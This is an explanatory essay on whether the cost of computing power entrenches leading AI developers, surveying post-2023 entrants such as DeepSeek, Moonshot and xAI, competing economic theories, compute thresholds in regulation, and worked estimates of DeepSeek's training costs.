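# New frontier AI developers since 2023 and whether computing costs entrench the leaders

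## The entrants, and what their arrival could show

"A handful of companies and research labs" build the world's most powerful AI systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, an industry tracking page from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known. Many others have tried to join them since the start of 2023. Elon Musk founded xAI, three researchers from Google and Meta founded Mistral in Paris, and the Chinese hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek. Several former OpenAI executives raised billions of dollars for their own startups. Over the same period, the computing power behind a leading model has multiplied each year, and governments have begun to write laws that depend on it.

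Expensive computing power should make it hard for newcomers to catch up, and people tend to treat each strong newcomer as proof that it doesn't. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Fortune (2026) reported that the release had challenged the idea that American firms could keep their lead simply by outspending Chinese rivals. Yet The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* reports that six months earlier Tang Jie, co-founder of another Chinese newcomer, Zhipu AI, had warned that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening", just after his company's triumphant stock market debut.

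### Why compute matters

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. AI companies improve their technology by scaling up two inputs, compute and labour, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). A model learns from data during a long computation called a training run, and developers measure the run's size in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Larger runs have tended to produce better models, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to describe it with scaling laws. The part of a model's text-prediction error above some minimum falls roughly as C^(−a), where C is the training compute and a is a small positive number, so each tenfold increase in C cuts that part of the error by about the same proportion.

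So progress by scale alone needs compute to multiply year after year. But a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute gets roughly the model the leader could have trained when it had that much, rather than one a tenth as good. Better methods can narrow the gap further.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates developers' computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed as a mixed stock of chips. It estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of that last figure had about as much as OpenAI did around the middle of 2024, a lag of roughly a year and a half.

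With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. It would have uses for that much compute beyond the final training run, which produces the released model. R&D compute also covers experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. A team with more chips can try more ideas and find out sooner which ones still work at a larger scale. Developers also need compute for inference, running trained models to answer users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

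Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Both companies own little hardware and rent mostly from hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). A newcomer can also rent if it can find funding.

### The frontier, entry and entrenchment

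The frontier is the set of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and a developer is at the frontier when its best model is among them. There is no agreed limit on how far a model can trail the best and still count. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of firms near the frontier, has no formal selection criteria. Epoch AI favours firms with near-frontier models or major commercial importance, and has so far left out Alibaba for lack of data. The frontier also moves, so a firm can improve its models every few months and still fall behind.

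An entrant is a developer founded since the start of 2023, or an older one whose first competitive general-purpose model came after that date.

A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that keeps new firms from competing with established ones. Entrenchment is a stronger condition, in which the same few developers stay in the lead because others cannot get or afford the compute. A high barrier does not entrench the leaders if investors keep paying for new firms to enter. Entrenchment can also exist behind a low barrier, if training a decent model is easy but training one of the best is close to impossible. This would be easy to miss, since new firms would keep appearing.

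Talk of compute "entrenching" the leaders also conflates two claims. The first is that chips and electricity are so expensive that only a few firms can afford to develop frontier models, whatever the law. The second is that compute rules, rather than costs, shut newcomers out. These rules are laws that attach duties to models or developers above a given amount of compute, or that restrict who may buy AI chips.

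Evidence that computing costs keep entrants out is not evidence that regulation does, and vice versa. If a startup runs out of money long before its models reach any legal threshold, cost stopped it, not regulation. If a law requires every developer above a threshold to publish safety reports, the reports may cost very little compared with chips, whose price would not fall if the law were repealed. The law may also mainly burden established firms, because they are the ones above the threshold.

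The claims do overlap on export controls. An American rule that bars Chinese firms from buying the best chips makes compute scarcer and more expensive for them, so a Chinese developer's difficulties can come from both law and cost. The evidence from Moonshot's Kimi K3 is disputed. Admirers took the model as evidence that Chinese developers can keep pace despite the controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), but a White House official accused Moonshot of training it on restricted Nvidia chips. If the official is right, K3 is evidence that the controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot, and much weaker evidence that a developer can manage without them.

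### The main entrants

| Developer | Founded | Country | Main backers | How it gets compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | United States | Elon Musk; now part of SpaceX | Mostly its own data centres |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | Samsung, ASML, PSG Equity, Nvidia | Its own capacity and a partnership with Microsoft |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | Liang Wenfeng, Tencent, CATL | Nvidia chips; reportedly Huawei chips too |
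| Moonshot | 2023 | China | Alibaba, Tencent | Nvidia chips, allegedly including restricted ones |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | United States | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Nvidia | Google chips at first; Nvidia systems under a 2026 deal |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | United States | Nvidia, Lightspeed, Sequoia | Unclear |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | United States | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia | Nvidia systems, with a gigawatt or more due from early 2027 |
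| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 2019 | China | Chinese state funds, Tencent, Meituan | Chinese cloud companies; some Huawei chips |
| MiniMax | 2021 | China | Alibaba, Tencent, miHoYo | Cloud companies in China and Singapore |

Among the entrants, only xAI relied on owning its hardware. According to Epoch AI, before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major developer without another line of business that owned most of the compute it used. Mistral is moving part of the way in that direction. It raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, partly to expand its compute, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.) Mistral and Microsoft also expanded their partnership in July 2026. The partnership runs on NVIDIA's newest systems, named Vera Rubin.

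NVIDIA both supplies chips to and invests in startups founded by former OpenAI staff. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). 卜 reported in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* that the company had relied mainly on Google's chips. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in the company and a supply of Vera Rubin systems that would raise the startup's compute by an order of magnitude. The companies did not disclose the sum, but a person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion, according to Seetharaman (2026) in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded, had made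 a similar deal with NVIDIA in March for an investment and at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. For comparison, all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts.

DeepSeek, the developer people cite most often as proof that a small budget is enough, was for years the notable exception because it took no outside money. That changed in June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* that rising compute costs and competition for staff had increased its need for capital. By November a second round had valued the company at about $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

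Moonshot has raised money almost as fast. It raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion (the $45.2 billion in ChinaTechNews.com's headline is in Singapore dollars). By August it had reportedly opened another round at a valuation of $50 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish unusually detailed prospectuses. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reviews both. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and calls this a "light-asset" strategy. Zhipu seems to have bought some hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies.

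It is harder to establish which chips the Chinese firms use. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six companies, including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and concludes that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives. Z.ai is the only notable developer whose own training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. Reports that DeepSeek trains on Ascend chips are common, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its technical papers.

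The same few backers recur in the table, which bears on entrenchment. Tencent holds a stake in all four Chinese firms, and Nvidia has invested in most of the others. The need for compute has not stopped these founders from starting companies, but it has determined whose backing they require.

### Three tests

For each entrant, we can ask whether the firm started, reached the frontier, and stayed there as an independent developer.

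All nine pass the first test, which shows only that the barrier to entry does not stop a well-connected founder from raising money and hiring staff. The second tests whether a latecomer can catch up, which is harder to judge because the frontier has no sharp boundary. ChinaTechNews.com wrote that K3 "approached the performance of frontier models", which could count as a near miss or a pass depending on how strict the standard is. A verdict is therefore of little use unless it specifies the date and the measure used.

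The third test decides whether the leaders are entrenched, because entrenchment is defined as a lasting advantage. "Independent" has to mean that no other company controls the developer. Renting chips can't disqualify a developer, or OpenAI and Anthropic would fail too. Minority shareholders don't disqualify one either, even if they are competitors, as with MiniMax, whose major investors before it went public included subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, which both build rival models. DeepSeek's new shareholders mostly invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and ordinary investors get no votes. xAI is not independent, because SpaceX now owns it outright. A developer that reaches the frontier and then needs a richer owner to stay there is poor evidence against entrenchment, however good its models are.

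### Why counting entrants is weak evidence

The number of entrants in the table can't show how many teams the cost of compute has deterred. Those teams would be the best evidence of a barrier, but a group that priced a frontier training programme and gave up, or built a product on somebody else's model instead, doesn't appear on any list of entrants.

Another problem is that entrenchment might itself attract entrants. Investors who expect the winners to be hard to dislodge have good reason to back even unlikely contenders early, while they still have a chance of owning part of a winner. Many new AI startups are therefore roughly what we would expect whether or not computing costs entrench the leaders, so their arrival is weak evidence for either view.

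Survival is not a much better measure, because investors can keep a company going for years before anyone learns whether it works. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by late August 2026 without releasing a product, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might be close to doing so. Its work may turn out to be brilliant, but until there is a model to test, its funding shows only what investors believe about Sutskever. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July 2026, so its record at the frontier is only a few months long.

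Visible distress among entrants also doesn't settle much about whether computing costs entrench the leaders. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles* contrasted its success with the troubles of China's "six little dragons": MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, Stepfun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Anyone who wrote off all six then would have been wrong about Moonshot within eighteen months. When such firms do fail, a lack of compute is rarely the only possible cause. Global Neighbours' *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* describes Chinese founders as short of both chips and funding, with 01.AI's funding at less than a tenth of OpenAI's.

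The number of entrants also depends on the starting date. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, which places it among the established firms, but it could fairly be counted as an entrant because it first offered its Claude models to the public in March 2023. Of the five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated for December 2025, only xAI (by then listed under its new name, SpaceXAI) was founded in 2023 or later, and it came last, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents. A cut-off of 2021 would also include Anthropic, which ranked third with nearly twice as many.

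## Four readings of the new entrants

Economists and lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same newcomers. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Lina Khan, who had just stepped down as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, published *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025). It called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine", a warning about too little competition. Six days later, Mark Jamison's *DeepSeek’s Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025) described the company as a competitor that had gone around the barriers Khan thought insurmountable.

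There are four main views of what the entrants show. Some people think the field is open, and others think it is closing. A third group expects a small, closed set of leaders with a crowded market behind them. A fourth worries more about the laws governments might attach to compute than about its cost. Several authors hold more than one view.

### The field is open

A market with one seller can still be competitive, according to the theory of contestable markets, which the American economist William Baumol set out in 1982. If the only airline flying between two towns raises its fares, a rival can move a plane onto the route, undercut the first airline, and take the plane elsewhere once fares have fallen. The threat of this "hit-and-run" entry keeps fares near cost, so the number of airlines on the route is a poor measure of how competitive it is.

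For this to work, the rival has to be able to leave without losing its investment. The plane is expensive, but the airline can use it on another route or sell it, so its cost isn't sunk (unrecoverable). A frontier AI developer can stop renting chips when the contract ends, or sell the ones it owns. But it can't get back the money it spent on a failed experiment, and a finished model loses much of its value once a better one is available at the same price. A large part of the developer's spending is therefore sunk, and Baumol's strict conditions don't hold.

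People who call the field open mostly rely on the weaker claim that a newcomer doesn't have to repeat the leader's spending, because it can copy much of what that spending produced. Goldstein and Salib make the most developed recent case for this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that a rival can train an equally good one cheaply six months later. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. They expect this "fast-following" to continue indefinitely, because under the scaling laws a developer saves a lot by stopping slightly short of the frontier, and because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability.

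Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the leading developers have increased the compute in their frontier models by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer that matches today's best model six months from now needs about half the compute of the best model at that time, even if methods don't improve. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, the follower needs a little over a quarter of the leader's compute to be six months behind, and about 8% to be a year behind. That would put a one-year lag within reach of a compute-poor developer, one with roughly a tenth or less of the leaders' compute. This rough calculation covers only the final training run and assumes that followers learn the new methods as soon as the leaders do.

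New entrants get some of their knowledge from published research and open-weight models, and some from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bruegel (2025), a think tank in Brussels, described AI models as increasingly "free-riding on, and extracting knowledge from, each other", and said that cheaper, smaller models had sharpened price competition.

Goldstein and Salib also think large user bases matter less than they used to. AI companies seemed likely to gain an advantage from their users' data, much as a social media service becomes more valuable to its users when others join. But developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment, checks its answers and learns from the ones that worked. Engineers build these environments, so a company can have good ones without a large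 user base.

If this argument is right, the shift to reinforcement learning removes a newcomer's need for existing users, but it may also increase the need for compute. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, had already pointed out that simulated environments and synthetic data use more compute, which makes compute more important as a barrier to entry. If they are right, the shift helps a newcomer that has chips but no users, and does little for one that has neither.

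Schrepel and Pentland (2023) gave an earlier, more cautious version of the open view in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*. They found competition "highly dynamic" and listed technical advances that were making models cheaper to train and adapt. One of these let developers adapt a model by training one ten-thousandth as many parameters. But they worried about a feedback loop in which more users lead to better training, which attracts more users. The loop weakens as a model gains users, since the ten-millionth user improves it less than the first. They declined to say whether costs would concentrate the market, and mainly recommended that governments protect existing competition.

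The essays that followed R1 were bolder. Jamison wrote that "barriers that seem insurmountable are always temporary." An essay in City Journal replied to Khan that DeepSeek couldn't have succeeded if the technology giants were as dominant as she believed. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Breaking the Moat* was also hopeful, but cautioned that DeepSeek had built on years of costly research by OpenAI and Anthropic. Following other companies works only while one of them is willing to go first. The word "temporary" also leaves out how long a barrier lasts, which is the important part, because a fifteen-year barrier would entrench the leaders in a way that a six-month one would not.

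Some of the best evidence for the open view comes from prices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculates that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the same period, the number of developers in its data rose from 9 to 47. The OECD also tracks which models offer the best performance available at their price. The number of developers with a model in that group rose from two to eight in about three years, and models usually stayed in it for only a few months. However, a cheap model of middling quality can qualify, so the figure doesn't mean that eight developers were at the frontier.

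Cheaper models behind the frontier could also limit what the leaders charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes this argument, comparing MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. But if customers would pay about 22 times as much per token for the better model, one that is a few months behind is not a very close substitute for them.

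Goldstein and Salib name only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" as being at the leading edge. They claim that these firms can't monopolise useful AI, because almost-as-good models will always be cheap. That can be true even if the same few developers stay at the frontier for decades. They also argue that a little market power may be desirable because the profits pay for innovation. This fits poorly with their confidence that followers can copy the leaders, because if each advance can be reproduced cheaply within six months, it isn't obvious who will keep paying for the next one.

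### The field is closing

The simplest argument for concentration is that AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so two firms that train equivalent models pay twice for much the same thing. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made this case, according to Goldstein and Salib, and want governments to consider regulating prices or funding public alternatives. Sitaraman addresses the apparent counterexample of DeepSeek in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, describing it as a small firm that matched or beat the American giants "with a fraction of the resources".

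Natural monopoly is a poor description of what has happened so far, since several firms have kept duplicating each other's spending for years. A theory from the economist John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* fits better. It explains why an industry can have a few large firms rather than one, and why market growth doesn't make room for more.

In a standard model of an industry, every firm pays the same entry cost F, such as the price of a factory, and sells the same product. If customers spend a total of S, each of N firms earns S/N² before paying its entry cost. New firms keep arriving until S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F). If the market grows a hundredfold, the number of firms grows tenfold, and no firm stays dominant for long.

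Sutton then let firms choose how much to spend. A firm can pay more at the outset for a better product, through research or advertising, and customers pick whichever product gives them the most quality for their money. Suppose that 1% more quality costs β% more. In a larger market, better quality wins more revenue, so each firm raises its spending to keep up with the others, and F grows in proportion to S. In the simplest version of the model, the number of firms settles where

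N + 1/N = 2 + β/2.

The number of firms the market can support doesn't depend on its size. If β is 4, there is room for three firms, whether customers spend a billion dollars or a trillion. Sutton called these costs endogenous because the firms' rivalry sets them. He compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries and found that the ones with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even where the market was large.

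One could apply this to AI because developers choose how much to spend on a model, can use scaling laws to predict roughly what they will get for it, and have many customers who want the best one. As AI revenue grows, a newcomer has more customers to win, but the leaders also have more money to spend on staying ahead.

Korinek and Vipra come close to this argument. They warn that rising investment requirements are reducing the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They say market growth could offset this, but that it is unclear whether the market or the required investment will grow faster. Market growth is less reassuring in Sutton's model, because it drives the spending up.

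His model does assume that a firm that spends less gets a worse product and can't copy the better one. If fast followers can reproduce a frontier model within months for a small part of the cost, spending no longer gives a lasting advantage, and the number of firms can rise with the market again. The deepest disagreement between people who think the field is open and people who think it is closing is probably over whether a few months' lead is worth what it costs.

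In their 2024 paper *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reach a similar forecast without assuming that the leaders can protect their knowledge. Following the management scholar David Teece's 1986 work, they ask whether an innovator can keep others from using its invention, and whether anyone who wants to profit from the invention needs other assets that are hard to get. They argue that patents and secrecy won't keep rivals in AI out for long, but that a developer also needs compute to train and run its models, as well as data that isn't public. Established firms control much of both. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj therefore expect a "highly concentrated market structure" in which newcomers mostly build applications on top of other companies' models, much as app developers do on smartphones.

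This reading has historical precedents. Competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's online shop well, but that didn't help them much. Azoulay and colleagues add that early success creates further assets, such as user data and expertise in safety. They thought the best hope for an open market was that one "rogue" technology giant would give its models away to weaken the others. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that it would keep doing so.

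But cloud companies earn money by renting out chips, and several of them compete for customers. Compute entrenches the leaders in this way only if its owners favour their own models or partners when it matters. Jack Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, thinks they have both the means and the motive to do so. He writes that the industry "seems poised to become less competitive over time", and that control of computing infrastructure, data and distribution lets the established firms "effectively pick winners and losers". The AI Now Institute had reached the same conclusion by April 2023, when it published "Large Scale AI Models Entrench Big Tech Power", an article cited by Schrepel and Pentland.

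Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, call the middle ground a "quasi-essential facility". A rival can operate without access to such a facility, but performs so much worse that customers find it less attractive. On this account, a startup without privileged access to compute can survive and release models, but never quite catches up. Marty and Warin think efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can "ease but not eliminate" the disadvantage. Küsters and Kullas (2026) came to much the same view when they revisited their 2024 assessment of the industry. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, they write that compute "remains the most significant bottleneck".

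Khan's argument differs from these, though people often group them together. She thinks dominance has made American companies complacent. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* quotes her as saying that a Chinese firm had seemingly challenged the giants "on the cheap", despite their far greater money and computing power. This comes close to conceding that compute is less of a barrier than people had thought. She objects to companies buying their rivals, and that objection doesn't depend on the price of chips.

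The OECD reports the falling prices and new developers that supporters of the open view cite, but it still calls the structural risks to competition "real, persistent and expected to intensify". It points to the concentrated supply of chips and cloud services, and to the possibility that leading developers will give only selected partners access to their most capable models. Such restrictions would greatly hinder fast-following, because a developer needs access to a model to distil it.

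### Two tiers

Vipra and Korinek made the most specific forecast. In September 2023 they predicted a market with "very few market leaders and intense competition behind the frontier". Their reasons were about the future, although the first half of the prediction may have looked like a description of the present, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was then clearly ahead of every other model.

They started with compute. They judged that costs on the scale of the $1.2 billion Microsoft had reportedly spent on a supercomputer for OpenAI weren't high enough to keep rivals out for long. They expected the serious barrier to come from attempts to build larger and more capable models. Developers behind the frontier could use older, more plentiful chips and take longer over training. Staff were also easier to find behind the frontier. Few engineers knew how to build a frontier model, and most of them already worked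 for the leaders, but many more could build a model of the previous generation. Growing secrecy would make the leaders' methods harder to copy.

Vipra and Korinek doubted the claim, made in a leaked Google memo in May 2023, that small models could approach the abilities of large ones by training on their outputs. They cited research showing that such imitations matched the style of the larger models on general questions but not their breadth or depth. This technique, known as distillation, has become much more important since then, so this part of the forecast is among the most likely to be out of date.

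By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra had changed their tone. The new version of their paper described a market of "fierce competition", in which 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which they said showed how open the frontier was "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few people can afford those amounts, so the frontier would be contestable only by the very wealthy.

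The 16 developers that passed the original GPT-4 are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by then. On LMSYS, a model that scores Δ points above another should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and the original GPT-4 scored 1,186, which gives the newer model about a 71% chance of winning. Passing the original GPT-4 therefore put a developer in the group behind the frontier, which the forecast had expected to be crowded. The scores of the top four developers are a bigger problem for the forecast. OpenAI had lost its large lead, and its best model had less than a 58% chance of beating the one from Anthropic, which was in fourth place. Vipra and Korinek never gave a number for "very few", so whether four still qualifies is a matter of judgment.

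A fair test of the forecast would use dated rankings to count the developers with a model at the frontier and those with a model that trails it by, say, a year or less. The forecast fails if the first group becomes crowded, or if the second shrinks because even following has become too expensive. It doesn't cover which firms will lead, so it would still hold if xAI replaced one of the leaders and the total stayed at four, even though the old leaders weren't entrenched.

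The 2024 version moved most of the danger into the future. Korinek and Vipra compared AI with online platforms, where many entrants also competed at a loss early on before a few survivors took over. They think AI lacks the strongest force behind that outcome, since one person gains little from other people's use of ChatGPT. But AI has its own feedback loop, because a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster. Unless progress gets harder at the same rate, the leader's advantage grows each year. In late 2024 the evidence for this loop was thin (AI produced about a quarter of Google's new code). AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which makes the loop a more serious concern.

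This loop would count against the open view in particular. Fast-following depends on the lag staying roughly constant, and the lag might grow if the leaders keep their best models for internal use.

### The danger lies in the rules

Some people who aren't worried about the price of chips are worried about regulation. Schrepel and Pentland noticed in 2023 that the first calls to regulate generative AI were coming from the industry's largest companies, which "may already be showing a desire to raise barriers to entry". They wanted the field to stay as "permissionless" as possible. They argued that governments should publish an assessment of whether a new rule leads to monopoly power before adopting it, and should avoid compliance costs that small and medium-sized firms can't reasonably afford.

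Schrepel and Pentland were writing about regulation in general, and Vipra and Korinek applied the argument to compute. OpenAI's researchers had suggested restricting the use of large amounts of computing power, and the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had both asked for more regulation. Vipra and Korinek wrote that, whatever the motives, established firms can comply with such rules more easily. Compliance has large fixed costs, so "a greater compliance burden can entrench monopolies". They still wanted regulators to set quality and safety standards for the most capable models, but they worried that the companies subject to the rules would help to write them.

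If a law required every developer to spend $5 million a year on testing and reporting, that would be 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year and 10% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. The smaller company might give up or never find investors.

A compute threshold can avoid this, since the company with $50 million falls below it and the duties land mainly on the leaders. Beyond the newcomers that cost already excludes, the rules would keep out only those with enough money for the chips but too little for the lawyers, and that gap seems narrow.

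I don't expect the gap to stay the same width, however, because a threshold in FLOP is fixed while FLOP get cheaper. Over the period Korinek and Vipra cover, the compute in frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year while spending on it grew about 3.1-fold, so the price of a given amount of compute fell by about a quarter each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million when a law passes would cost about $24 million five years later. Unless someone updates the threshold, it will gradually cover developers it was meant to exempt.

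Money may also be the wrong measure of the burden. Delay and legal liability could hurt a startup more than the price of an audit, and investors might avoid a company about to cross a threshold. If so, we should see developers keeping their training runs just below the threshold or moving them to another country. The defence of thresholds doesn't apply to export controls, which keep compute from developers that can afford it.

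### Where the four views disagree

Much of the argument so far is about theory, and the theories are all coherent. They differ on a handful of facts:

- How much must a newcomer spend before it has a model at the frontier, and how much of that could it recover if it gave up? Baumol's argument needs the unrecoverable part to be small. Sutton's needs it to grow as the market grows.
- How long does it take followers to match a frontier model, and with how much less compute? Goldstein and Salib expect a lag of about six months at a small part of the cost. If the lag is lengthening, secrecy or the leaders' use of their own models may be the reason.
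- How much more will customers pay for the best model than for one that is six months old? If the answer is "very little", the leaders will struggle to pay for their lead.
- Can a latecomer with enough money reach the frontier and stay there? xAI is the obvious case.
- Do entrants survive as independent developers, or do they end up with an owner that can supply their compute? Azoulay and colleagues would expect most of them to be absorbed or to retreat into applications.
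- Has the leaders' share of the world's AI compute risen or fallen as the total has grown? A rising share is what we would expect if the field is closing, though it would matter less if followers need only a tenth as much.
- Has any developer cancelled, shrunk or moved a training run because of a compute rule, when it could have paid for the chips?

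## What it costs to reach the frontier

DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for training its V3 model in 2024, and OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's figure covers a single final training run, while OpenAI's covers all of the company's computing for a year, including answering its customers. People quote both figures as the price of frontier AI, which makes the barrier to entry look either trivial or insurmountable.

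### Pricing a final training run

Outsiders can estimate what a final run cost if they know the size of the model and how much text it learned from. A model's parameters are the numbers it adjusts as it learns, and its training text comes in tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the usual rule:

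training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. Each layer sends a token to only 6 of 384 small "expert" networks, plus one that every token uses. Putting all 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula would overstate the compute 33-fold. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

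A second formula turns FLOP into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the peak number of FLOP per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves. It is usually well under half because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula for Chinese models in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI. They assume Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. They also assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, V4-Pro would need 10.9 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million.

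That is an original estimate and not DeepSeek's own figure. DeepSeek's account of how it trained V4-Pro gives no chip type, chip-hours or cost. The main clue is a remark, which The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* picked out, that DeepSeek had validated its method of spreading the experts over many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei processors. The estimate moves a good deal with the assumptions:

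| Assumptions for V4-Pro | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H800 at 16-bit speed, 25% utilisation, $2 an hour | 10.9 million | $22 million |
| 8-bit speed instead | 7.1 million | $14 million |
| 35% utilisation instead | 7.8 million | $16 million |
| 15% utilisation instead | 18.2 million | $36 million |
| $1.50 an hour instead | 10.9 million | $16 million |
| $3 an hour instead | 10.9 million | $33 million |
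| 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour | 7.8 million | $12 million |
| 15% utilisation and $3 an hour | 18.2 million | $54 million |

DeepSeek published V3's chip-hours, which provide a check on the utilisation figure. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The training used 2.664 million H800-hours, so the chips averaged about 35% of their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, which raises that percentage. If V4-Pro achieved the same utilisation on the same chips, it cost about $16 million to train.

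V4's training probably ran less smoothly than V3's. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks while training V3, but "notable instability challenges" with V4, and one of its remedies slowed training by about 20% whenever it was switched on. The factor of six also omits some of the extra computation needed to relate distant words to one another, and V4-Pro trained on passages of up to a million tokens. The formula also excludes post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then taught a single model to imitate them.

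Even so, the cost of the final training run stays in the tens of millions of dollars. $22 million is 0.3% of what DeepSeek raised in June 2026. If the final run were the only barrier, every entrant with serious backing could afford several a year.

### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the model's famous $5.576 million training cost into three parts. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens accounts for $5.328 million, training the model to handle longer documents for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. These are estimates, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the chip-hours used by an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

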